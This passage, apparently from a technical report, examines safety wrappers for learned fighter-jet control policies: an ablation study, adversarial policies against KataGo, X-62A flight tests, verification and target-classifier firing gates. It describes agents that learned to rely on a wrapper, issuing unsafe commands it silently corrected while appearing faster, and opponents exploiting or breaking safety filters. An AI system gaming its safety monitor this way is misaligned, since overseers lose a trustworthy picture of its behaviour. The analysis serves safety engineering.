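The most detailed evidence on how wrappers affect training comes from *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Vanderbilt University. An ablation study adds or removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. The researchers trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations.

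The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking task, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must get within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. To keep it from arriving too fast, a speed limit of about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres falls as the craft gets closer. The team used two reinforcement-learning algorithms and four wrappers. The wrappers either switched to a backup controller or changed the command as little as possible, and they either used a safe set computed beforehand or found it by simulating the backup.

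Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training agents. Two used no wrapper, one with a penalty for breaking the limit and one without. The other three used a wrapper and differed in what happened when it intervened: the agent got no penalty, got a penalty, or learned from the wrapper's command as if it had chosen that command itself. The team then tested each trained agent 100 times on its task, with the wrapper on and with it off.

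Some agents learned to depend on the wrapper. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained behind a switching wrapper that simulated its backup, with no penalty for interventions, docked successfully in 92% of tests with the wrapper on and 34% with it off. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap but lowered success with the wrapper on. Those agents succeeded in 73% of tests with the wrapper and 46% without. In three dimensions, the penalised agents showed no dependence, succeeding in 89% of tests with the wrapper and 92% without. Dependence varied with the random seed, so two agents trained in the same way can differ in whether they need the wrapper.

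Success rates can also hide a policy's dependence on its wrapper. The table gives the two-dimensional results for PPO, the algorithm that benefited more from wrappers, with a switching wrapper that uses a precomputed safe set. The last two columns show the average number of time steps per test in which the wrapper intervened or, with the wrapper off, the craft broke a limit.

| Training | Success, wrapper on | Success, wrapper off | Steps with an intervention (on) | Steps in violation (off) |
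|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 of 451 | 132 of 261 |
| No wrapper, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 of 763 | 1.1 of 759 |
| Wrapper, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Wrapper, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 of 710 | 1.2 of 703 |
| Wrapper, learning from its commands | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 | 18 of 18 |

When the wrapper was turned off, the success rate of the agents in the third row hardly changed, but they broke the limits in two thirds of their time steps. With the wrapper on, they issued unsafe commands for about 70% of each test. Nothing in their training discouraged this, because the wrapper replaced each unsafe command and they still got the reward for moving closer.

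They also finished in about half the time the penalised agents took. A developer who judged policies only on speed, with the wrapper always on, would choose the one that relies on the wrapper.

The more often a wrapper has to intervene during a flight, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose it fails to hold the limit in one of every 100,000 steps in which it intervenes. With one intervention per flight, it would fail about once in 100,000 flights. With 242, it would fail about once in 413 flights if failures are independent. Constant interventions also cannot serve as a warning, because an engineer cannot tell a dangerous situation from the policy's ordinary behaviour. And if the wrapper switches itself off after a sensor fault, as Auto GCAS does, the policy's next command may take the aircraft past the limit.

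Learning from the wrapper's commands worked worst. The agents in the last row never docked, and the wrapper overrode essentially every command. In the pendulum task, agents trained this way with PPO lasted all 200 steps with the wrapper but only 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the wrapper's interventions kept the agents from exploring alternatives near the limit.

Overall, they recommend training without a wrapper and penalising violations. If violations are unacceptable even in training, as on real hardware, they advise using a wrapper with a penalty for interventions. For a fighter policy that trains in simulation, the first option looks sensible, with the wrapper added afterwards. In the second row of the table, adding a wrapper that the agents had not trained with made almost no difference because they seldom triggered it. But docking has no opponent, and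 an enemy could force a fighter policy to trigger its wrapper far more often than its training would lead it to. The policy should therefore probably also get some practice with the wrapper on.

### Opponents who know the limits

An opponent who knows a limit knows something the aircraft will not do and can exploit this. Banger flew down towards the hard deck in his last AlphaDogfight round for this reason, and opponents could use similar tactics against other limits.

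In a head-on pass, an aircraft that obeys the 500-foot separation rule has to break off early, while an opponent that ignores the rule can keep shooting as long as it keeps its nose on the turning aircraft. Even without shooting, the opponent can make the filter turn a protected aircraft away whenever it chooses by flying straight at it.

A time window on firing gives the opponent a safe period before the window closes. With the missile in the earlier example, the gate blocks a shot at 16 km for the last 20 seconds of the window. Even at the minimum distance of 5 km, the flight takes just over six seconds, so the fighter cannot fire at all in the last six seconds. An authorisation requirement is vulnerable to jamming, because a gate that correctly blocks firing without a signal also blocks it when the enemy has jammed the signal.

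Predictable overrides are another weakness. An opponent that knows the backup is a level turn towards the shorter side can work out where the aircraft will be several seconds later and aim there. The filter could choose at random among several safe manoeuvres, which would keep the guarantee and make the response harder to anticipate. Keeping the limits secret also helps, but probably not for long, since an enemy can infer an altitude floor or a boundary by watching where the aircraft turns back.

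In all these cases the limit holds, but enforcing it makes the aircraft fight less effectively. An opponent could also try to break the limit by making one of the wrapper's assumptions false, for instance by turning harder than the model allows or feeding false positions to the sensors. *Not an Accident* (2026) found weaknesses in existing safety filters for humanoid robots that an attacker could exploit to cause collisions.

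### Adversarial policies

Opponents can also exploit habits of the policy that its developers do not know about. Researchers look for these by freezing a trained policy, the victim, and training a new one, the adversary, solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed that this works in simulated contests between humanoid robots, such as a penalty shootout, against victims trained for at least 680 million time steps.

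*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against a version that chose moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Amateurs could easily beat this adversary.

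The researchers then added a hard-coded rule, in effect a shield, that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version, which was nearly as strong as the original.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the shielded KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the version that did not look ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched enough before each move to play far better than any human. The adversary never used the passing trick. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The shield enforced its rule in every game that KataGo lost. Similarly, a fighter could stay above the hard deck in every engagement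 and still keep getting shot down.

Part of the explanation is how such policies are trained. In self-play, a policy learns by playing against copies of itself, so it may seldom meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes that self-play cannot guarantee reaching an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, in a finite amount of training. Heron's league for AlphaDogfight added variety by using many versions of its agent, but they all came from the same training process.

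An enemy air force would find this attack harder than the researchers did, because the adversaries needed unlimited queries to KataGo's network. To get that access, an enemy would need a copy of the policy, perhaps from a captured aircraft. The second adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs that it had not trained on. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick from game records alone and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without any help from a computer. An enemy that understands a weakness may therefore be able to exploit it without a copy of the policy.

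Retraining has so far given only partial protection. KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and the original adversary stopped winning against later versions. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and brought its win rate back up to 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences in more depth.

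After more training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary used a completely different trick to beat it in 91% of games at a moderate search setting. Another defence trained KataGo over nine rounds in which the adversary and the victim took turns improving. The final victim beat all eight earlier adversaries, yet a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute won 81% of games against it. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against.

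More recent work has found some improvement. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat a frozen policy in a two-player game. Policies trained against a league or a growing pool of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that its method trains policies to cope better with unfamiliar partners and can also find weaknesses in existing policies. Its tests include a cooperative cooking game, so it is unclear how well the benefit would carry over to combat.

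*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simple retraining did not protect against its attacks, some of which were in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. One existing defence worked, but only with one victim and one adversary, and only if the defender already knew about the attacker's policy. An air battle with several aircraft on each side meets neither condition.

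Developers can use the same technique before an enemy does. A test team could freeze a fighter policy together with its wrapper and train an opponent that is rewarded only for driving the aircraft across a limit, not for winning the fight. If the opponent succeeds, the team has found a hole in the wrapper's assumptions that ordinary test fights would probably have missed. If it fails, the wrapper may still have a hole that the search didn't find, since KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone is known to have found the ring.

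## Flight tests of learned fighter agents

Learned policies first flew a real fighter in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that AI agents controlled the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried Guardrails, on 12 flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California between 1 and 16 December. AFRL's own agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flew dogfights.

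DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the suppliers of the ACE agents. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* notes that Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021. The opponents were simulated, so the agents could not collide with them. The real limits included the edges of the test airspace, and AFRL wrote that both teams' agents stayed inside them. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results.

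### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A already had a wrapper, a set of "safety trips" that date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. This is the Simplex design with a person as the last stage of the backup. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and an ACE safety pilot, told the outlet that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

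The team did not change the trips when it installed the agents. Gray said every ACE flight was therefore rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. An AFRL official said his team could fly an agent, change it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. This let developers test immature software on a real jet, but it also means that a safe landing is mostly evidence about the trips, because the jet would probably have landed safely even if the agent had flown badly.

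### How the rules entered training and testing

Hefron told reporters that the agents learned from billions of simulated fights that included the mission's rules of engagement (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Those fights at first had no rule against overloading the airframe. AlphaDogfight had the same omission, but here the team added the structural limits before live flight, once the agents were consistently beating human pilots in simulation. A cap on g would not have been enough, because rolling hard during a hard pull loads one wing more than the pull alone.

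DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the Department of Defense's programme update, which lists the other rules. The department put flight envelope protection (keeping speed, g-load and angle of attack within bounds) and avoidance of the ground and other aircraft under safety. It put combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire" under ethics. In air-defence doctrine, a weapons engagement zone is a block of airspace in which one type of weapon is responsible for engaging threats. Pilots also use the term for the region in which a weapon can hit its target, and the department did not specify which it meant. A clear avenue of fire has nothing friendly in it. All the weapons were simulated, so a shot through a friendly aircraft would have been recorded in the data but would have harmed no one.

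Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software that connected the agents to the aircraft. The software included simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols, and the team used it to monitor the rules while preparing for a flight in May 2024. The laboratory did not explain whether the software could block a command that broke a training rule or only record the breach. This matters for interpreting the record that follows, because software that blocks such commands can produce a clean record even with a poor agent.

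Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the team tested whether the agents obeyed the pilots' rules first in simulation, then in the air. He also said that machine-learning software given the same task twice can produce "two completely different outcomes". This is partly because many learned policies choose their actions with some randomness, and partly because no two real passes begin from exactly the same state. So an agent that passes a test point once may fail it the next time.

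Shield AI's engineers also added a rule to training after early test flights. The test pilots said the company's agent was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that adding the rule immediately improved precision and safety, though the company gives no figures. Heron's agent had won AlphaDogfight by closing as fast as possible, and the tendency to seek short range seems to have carried over from simulation to flight.

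### The September 2023 dogfights

ACE flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The crews started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour", according to Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant.

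The 1,200 mph is almost certainly the two aircraft's closing speed, with each flying at about 600 mph. At that rate they together cover 1,760 feet per second, so at 2,000 feet apart they are 1.1 seconds from collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the speed as Mach 2, but that is at least 1,320 mph at any altitude, and F-16s don't dogfight that fast.

Two thousand feet is four times the 500-foot training distance. Shield AI also lists stricter "knock-it-off" criteria for ending a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet of separation. The altitude floor is ten times as high as AlphaDogfight's hard deck. An F-16 that dived through it vertically at 400 knots could still have pulled out at 5 g with thousands of feet to spare. These margins are sensible for a first test, but the closest reported pass stayed well outside the separation limit, so it is weak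 evidence about what an agent does at 500 feet.

Officials and contractors described the result in four ways.

- A DARPA video claimed that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.
- Valpiani said, as The Debrief quotes him, that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the campaign. In the same statement he credited the X-62A's safety features with allowing the team to take more technical risk.
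- The Air Force stated that test pilots did not have to use the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights", in a release by Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.
- Shield AI wrote that "ensuring near-zero safety violations was a top priority".

Shield AI's sentence describes an aim, and its wording allows for a few violations. That need not contradict Valpiani. Two aircraft passing at 900 feet would break Shield AI's stop criterion but not the 500-foot training rule, so the company could count a violation where the Air Force counted none. Shield AI may also have meant simulated fights or earlier flights. Because it is a contractor selling the software, its less absolute wording is somewhat more interesting than the officials'.

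The statement about the safety switch covers only a human's decision to disconnect the agent. A safety trip disconnects it automatically, so the flights could have included several trips without a pilot touching the switch. Hefron's similar statement that the crews on the earlier flights never had to take control away from the AI also doesn't rule out automatic trips. A count of trips would show how often an agent was heading for one of the aircraft's 200 limits, but nobody has published one.

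### What the ACE team kept back

Officials withheld the wins and losses, citing classification and national security. They also did not publish the number of engagements, the violation rate in simulation or in flight, or the number of fights that the crews called off early. DARPA's short announcement, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), gives none of these figures. Wins and losses have obvious military value. It is less clear what an enemy would gain from knowing how many times an agent came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft, though a rate measured near a particular limit might reveal where the agent flies badly.

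The number of flights is uncertain. The Department of Defense counted 21 through September 2023, which would include the dogfights against the F-16, but Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfight phase. Nobody has explained whether the 21 include all 12 of the December flights or only ACE's share of them, and the number of flights with a real opponent is not public. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024) reports that by May 2024 the X-62A had flown only about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

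### Have Remy

Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division spent 2025 on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. Missile evasion is a hard test of whether an agent respects flight limits, because using all the g and altitude it can get can help it evade the missile.

Lockheed trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. This technique, known as domain randomisation, is meant to stop an agent from relying on the quirks of any one simulator. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real aircraft would fall somewhere among the variations. The best agents moved up to more accurate simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A in about half a dozen flights that autumn.

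The missiles were simulated. In each run the crew picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". By design, the run ended and the crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit by it, or exceeded safety parameters. The participants have not published the parameters, or how many runs ended because the agent exceeded them. Lockheed claimed "over 100 test points" (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026) and a robust transfer from simulation to flight.

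The crews mostly saw what they expected, such as a roll onto the aircraft's back followed by a pull. But in one run the agent turned left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling. Wang floated out of his seat through "this big outside turn", which ended in a dive. Fighter pilots avoid this manoeuvre because negative g is miserable and the airframe tolerates much less of it than positive g. An agent has neither reason to avoid it unless its training provides one. The Guardrails flights a year earlier had a minimum of 0.2 g, which would have ruled out the manoeuvre. None of the participants described it as a violation, so Have Remy's limits probably allowed it.

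Lockheed also mentioned new monitoring algorithms that compare how an agent flies with how it flew in simulation. They could become a useful warning, since an agent that departs from its simulated behaviour is outside the conditions in which anyone checked its limits. The company has released no results for them.

### Live sensors and standard F-16s

The opponents in the first flights were computer-generated, and their positions were known exactly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticized the X-62A tests for not using real sensors, uncooperative adversaries, or contested conditions. HAVE HEAT addressed the criticism about sensors in April 2026. The X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track system, and an agent used its live data to intercept a real T-38 jet. The aircraft flew 27 such intercepts in eight flights, according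 to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the intercepts as successful but does not mention separation. The sensor matters for engagement limits because an infrared system only receives heat, so it measures direction well but has to estimate distance indirectly. Suppose its distance estimate has a standard deviation of 500 feet. To keep the chance of passing inside 500 feet at about 0.13%, the agent would have to aim to pass 2,000 feet away. With exact positions from a simulator, it would need a margin only for its own flying errors.

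Of these tests, a second project that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closest to the subject of enforced limits. Its crews put an outside company's agent on the X-62A and tested what Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, calls "enhanced safety rules to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating user-established operational limits". That sounds like a wrapper with adjustable settings, but the Air Force has not explained how the rules work, whether the agent was a neural network, whether it tried to cross a limit, or whether the rules held. The best public flight evidence on limit-enforcing software is still the Guardrails tests, in which Singletary and colleagues had a human pilot try to violate the limits.

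Agents have since flown other F-16s. Engineers in the VENOM programme fitted standard jets with a kit that lets an agent fly them. The jets began flying from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, and an agent took control in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). DARPA (2026) stresses that the kit does not change the jet's core software and that a pilot can switch between human and AI control.

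Because the core software is unchanged, the F-16's own limit on g presumably still applies, but DARPA does not mention anything like the X-62A's 200 monitored limits. If VENOM has no equivalent, the pilot has to notice the problem and flip the switch in time. Under its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, DARPA next plans to fly several agents at once beyond visual range, which would give the pilots more to watch.

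### Aircraft with nobody aboard

The Air Force wants these agents for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside piloted fighters. The Aviationist lists several candidates and experimental aircraft, including Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. It says the current generation can taxi, take off, patrol along preset waypoints and land, with people assigning the tasks, and it expects only later versions to evade missiles. No public record shows whether a learned dogfighting agent respects limits on one of these jets.

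An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot to take over after a safety trip, so every trip would have to end with the jet in a backup set of safe states, such as a holding circle inside the permitted area. A remote operator could take over while the radio link works, but an enemy will try to disrupt that link.

Some evidence exists for a small uncrewed aircraft. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes an interceptor drone whose learned policy failed in its first real flights. The researchers could not tell whether the policy or the drone's perception was at fault. Radio telemetry had also arrived 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flights, whereas the policy had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second. To separate the causes, the researchers replaced the real target with a virtual one. The policy then flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight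 against a moving one, and behaved much as it had in simulation.

In training, a run ended when the drone reached the target. In flight, the drone passed through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of the six stationary runs the policy made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back in view. It had never been trained on what to do after reaching the target. The same problem could affect a hard deck. If every simulated fight ends when the aircraft crosses the deck, the policy gets no practice below it, and an agent that drops 50 feet below the deck in a real flight may do anything, including continue to descend.

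### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If an agent breaks no rules in n flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n when that bound is small. For the 21 ACE flights, this approximation gives 14%, and the exact calculation gives 13%. An agent that broke a rule in 3% of its flights would have had a better-than-even chance of completing 21 flights without a violation.

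| Clean trials in a row | Highest violation rate not excluded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | One software version, flown once |
| 8 | 31% | The HAVE HEAT flights |
| 21 | 13% | The ACE flights |
| 100 | 3% | The Have Remy test points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | None so far |

*Only the ACE officials have claimed a clean record. The Have Remy and HAVE HEAT rows show what one would be worth.*

Counting engagements instead of flights would tighten the bound, but no one has published the number of engagements. If there were ten per flight, 21 flights would give 210 trials and lower the bound to about 1.4% per engagement. But engagements on the same flight are not independent, because they share an agent, a crew, a safety briefing and the weather, so the correct bound lies somewhere between 1.4% and the per-flight figure. The bound is weaker for the dogfights alone. If only five of the flights involved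 the live F-16, five flights without a violation would still be consistent with violations on 45% of such flights.

Software changes weaken the record further. The formula assumes that every trial tested the same thing, but the ACE team changed an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight, and Shield AI adjusted its agents from one sortie to the next. Counting only the last version's one or two flights would be too strict, since the versions shared most of their code and the engineers were presumably fixing faults. But fixing one fault can introduce another, and retraining a network can alter its behaviour in situations nobody was trying to change. Only the trip system has kept the same design through all these flights and the two decades before them, so its flights can be counted together.

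Showing that a policy violates a limit no more than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, or about 4,700 if one occurs. At one trial per flight and ACE's pace of 21 flights in ten months, 3,000 trials would take about 120 years. Have Remy completed roughly 17 test points per flight, and at that rate the trials would take about 180 flights. That would be expensive, but an air force could do it if it froze the software first.

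Simulators can easily supply a large sample, and Shield AI runs millions of simulated dogfights a day. A million without a violation would lower the bound to three in a million, but only for the simulator. Gray told the Los Angeles Times that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork", which is a little too dismissive of simulation. Flights would be better used to check the simulator, by measuring the distance to the limit on every pass instead of counting only violations. If 200 real passes had the same spread of closest distances as the simulated ones, the simulated violation rate would be more credible. It would still depend on rare, extreme passes that the 200 may not include.

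These flight tests did not include an opponent trying to cause a violation. The human F-16 pilots flew planned test points under the same safety rules and wanted everyone to land safely.

### What formal verification can prove

The Defense Department said its testing methods came "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program either proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the range, finds an input for which it does not, or runs out of time.

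Take a network with two neurons that controls how hard an aircraft pulls up near the hard deck. Its input x is the rate of descent, scaled so that −1 is a fast climb and 1 is a fast descent. Its output y is the pull, in g above level flight:

a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x), y = 0.5 + a − b

The engineer wants to prove that y is always positive, which would mean the network never pushes the nose down there. The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be as low as 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails. But a and b cannot take those values together, because a is 0 only when x is −1, and b is then 0 too.

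The program therefore splits the problem at x = 0. For negative x, b is 0 and a is at least 0, so y is at least 0.5. For positive x, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. The property holds for every input, including untested ones.

Each neuron of this type may need to be split into two cases, so 300 of them give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good tools avoid nearly all of these by calculating tighter ranges first. Their best-known test problem in aviation is a set of 45 small networks for collision avoidance between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Researchers have proved, for example, that the network will not give an all-clear when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. By 2023, the largest network in the field's annual competition was an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Proofs about larger networks usually have to address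 narrower questions, and those for this classifier covered changes to a small number of pixels.

These tools may well be able to answer a question about a single decision by a dogfighting policy with a few hundred neurons in each layer, such as whether it ever commands a push below 12,000 feet with the nose down. Proving that the policy respects a hard deck requires checking the whole flight. An engineer has to combine the network with the aircraft's equations of motion and follow every possible state forward through each decision. Each step has to round the set of possible states outwards to stay valid. If rounding adds 1% to the set's width each time, the set is about 20 times too wide after 300 decisions, or thirty seconds of flight. By then it will probably include states below the deck that the aircraft could never reach, so the proof fails even if the policy is safe.

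The standard F-16 problem shows how hard proving safety is even without a neural network. Published in 2018, it models the aircraft with 16 variables and a hand-written automatic dive recovery, similar in purpose to Auto GCAS, and asks whether the aircraft can hit the ground from a range of starting roll, pitch and yaw angles. In competitions, tools have usually searched for a crash, which can disprove safety but can't prove it. Adding a learned policy makes the problem harder, and adding an opponent makes it much harder, because the analysis must then cover everything the other pilot could do.

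Verification currently suits the parts around the policy, such as a short monitor or a simple backup manoeuvre, better than the policy itself. A proof about the network, like a test record, applies only to the weights it was made for, although a computer can rerun the proof overnight.

### Certification

In April 2024 Valpiani told reporters that an aircraft under machine-learning control had no pathway to flight certification. Kohler wrote that the Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in such systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A was allowed to fly this way for experiments because it was a test aircraft with a crew and a trip system, but that permission does not extend to a fleet.

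Part of the difficulty is documentation, which is required for good reason. Under civil aviation's main software standard, developers are expected to trace each piece of flight-critical code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. A neural network's weights do not correspond to requirements one by one. Regulators have begun to adapt. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Europe's aviation safety agency issued guidance the same year that left reinforcement learning for later. The American armed forces approve their own aircraft, so they need not wait for either agency, but they must also decide what evidence to accept.

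One answer is to approve the system around the network, and analysis for this has begun. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network, under run-time assurance, flies in formation with a lead aircraft. Under the test conditions, a human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test range, every scenario is planned and simulated beforehand, the lead aircraft manoeuvres reasonably, there is no adversary, and the safety boundaries leave a safety pilot room to recover. The analysis covers only a subset of what an operational system would need, and a fighter in combat could rely on almost none of these conditions.

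## Limits that depend on identifying the target

A wrapper enforces a limit according to its own inputs. If the altimeter reads 6,000 feet when the aircraft is at 4,000, a flawless run-time assurance system with a 5,000-foot floor will let the aircraft fly 1,000 feet below that floor and record no violation.

Engineers can manage this problem for altitude. A pressure altimeter converts air pressure into height, and if a pilot sets the local pressure wrong by a tenth of an inch of mercury, the reading is off by about 100 feet. Engineers know roughly how large such errors get, so they can raise the floor by that much. A radar altimeter provides an independent check near the ground.

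Rules such as "military vehicles only" leave no room for a safety margin because they depend on a classifier, usually a neural network, whose answer about the type of vehicle is either right or wrong. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, attacking the bus breaks the rule completely.

The limit "no friendly aircraft in the line of fire" is also hard to check because it requires evidence that something is absent. A gate can check the positions that friendly aircraft report by data link, but an aircraft with a failed radio sends no report, so the airspace around it looks empty. A stricter gate would count airspace as clear only if its own sensors had just searched it, but this would block many legitimate shots.

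Much of the theory behind wrappers does not address these problems. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that standard filters based on control barrier functions implicitly assume full perception of the environment. That assumption was reasonable for the X-62A flights of Singletary and colleagues, where every limit concerned the aircraft's own g-load, altitude or position.

### Confident and wrong

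Suppose the weapon-release gate from the previous sections also requires the classifier to be at least 95% confident that the target is a military vehicle. The classifier scores each type of vehicle it knows and scales the scores to add up to 100%. A classifier that knows only tanks, army trucks and buses has to divide the 100% among those three, even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester.

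The threshold can keep wrong shots to at most 5% for the mix of vehicles on which engineers tested the classifier. But the share of wrong shots also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in view, so it can exceed 5% with a different mix. In the table, where all the numbers are illustrative, the gate passes 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. The classifier is confidently wrong about that 1%.

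| Military vehicles in view | Civilian vehicles in view | Military vehicles passed | Civilian vehicles passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 990 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 2 | 1,998 | 1.8 | 20 | 92% |

The classifier, the threshold and the gate are the same in every row. On a battlefield with as many military vehicles as civilian ones, nearly all the vehicles the gate passes are military. On a road through a town, where ten vehicles in a thousand are military, about half of the vehicles it passes are civilian.

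To bring the wrong share in the third row below 5%, the gate could pass at most about one civilian vehicle in 2,100. Showing this would take a test on about 6,300 civilian vehicles with no wrong passes, by the same arithmetic as for clean flight records. The test vehicles would also have to resemble those in the area. Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, and it often isn't for objects unlike any in its training data.

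Requiring agreement over several images helps less than it seems to, because a lorry carrying pipes that looks like a rocket launcher in one image will probably look like one in the next. The learned policy can make such errors more frequent if it earns reward for every shot the gate allows, because training then favours the viewing angles from which the classifier is wrongly confident.

### Shields that allow for doubt

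A wrapper can account for the classifier's uncertainty. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) warns that a command based on a learned estimate can break a safety limit if the controller ignores the estimate's error. The method it builds on guarantees safety as long as that error stays within a fixed bound. Such a bound suits an estimate of distance, but not a classification of vehicle type.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that works with categories. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single answer into a list of plausible answers. Engineers run the classifier on labelled images not used in training, record the score it gives each true answer, and set a cut-off that, say, 95% of those scores clear. For a new image, the list contains every answer above the cut-off, so it includes the true one with at least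 95% probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every answer on the list.

The test case was an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway by camera, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. For each image, a classifier listed the likely combinations of sideways position and heading, out of 15 possible, and the shield allowed only actions that were safe for every combination on the list. Requiring more certainty made the lists longer, so the robot left the taxiway less often but more often had no safe action available. At 95% certainty, it completed its run more often than with a shield that used only the classifier's best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed its run less often than with that shield.

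A firing gate would always have an allowed action, because it can hold fire. If the list of possible identities for a vehicle were "rocket launcher or bus", the gate would block the shot, so it would also block some shots at valid targets.

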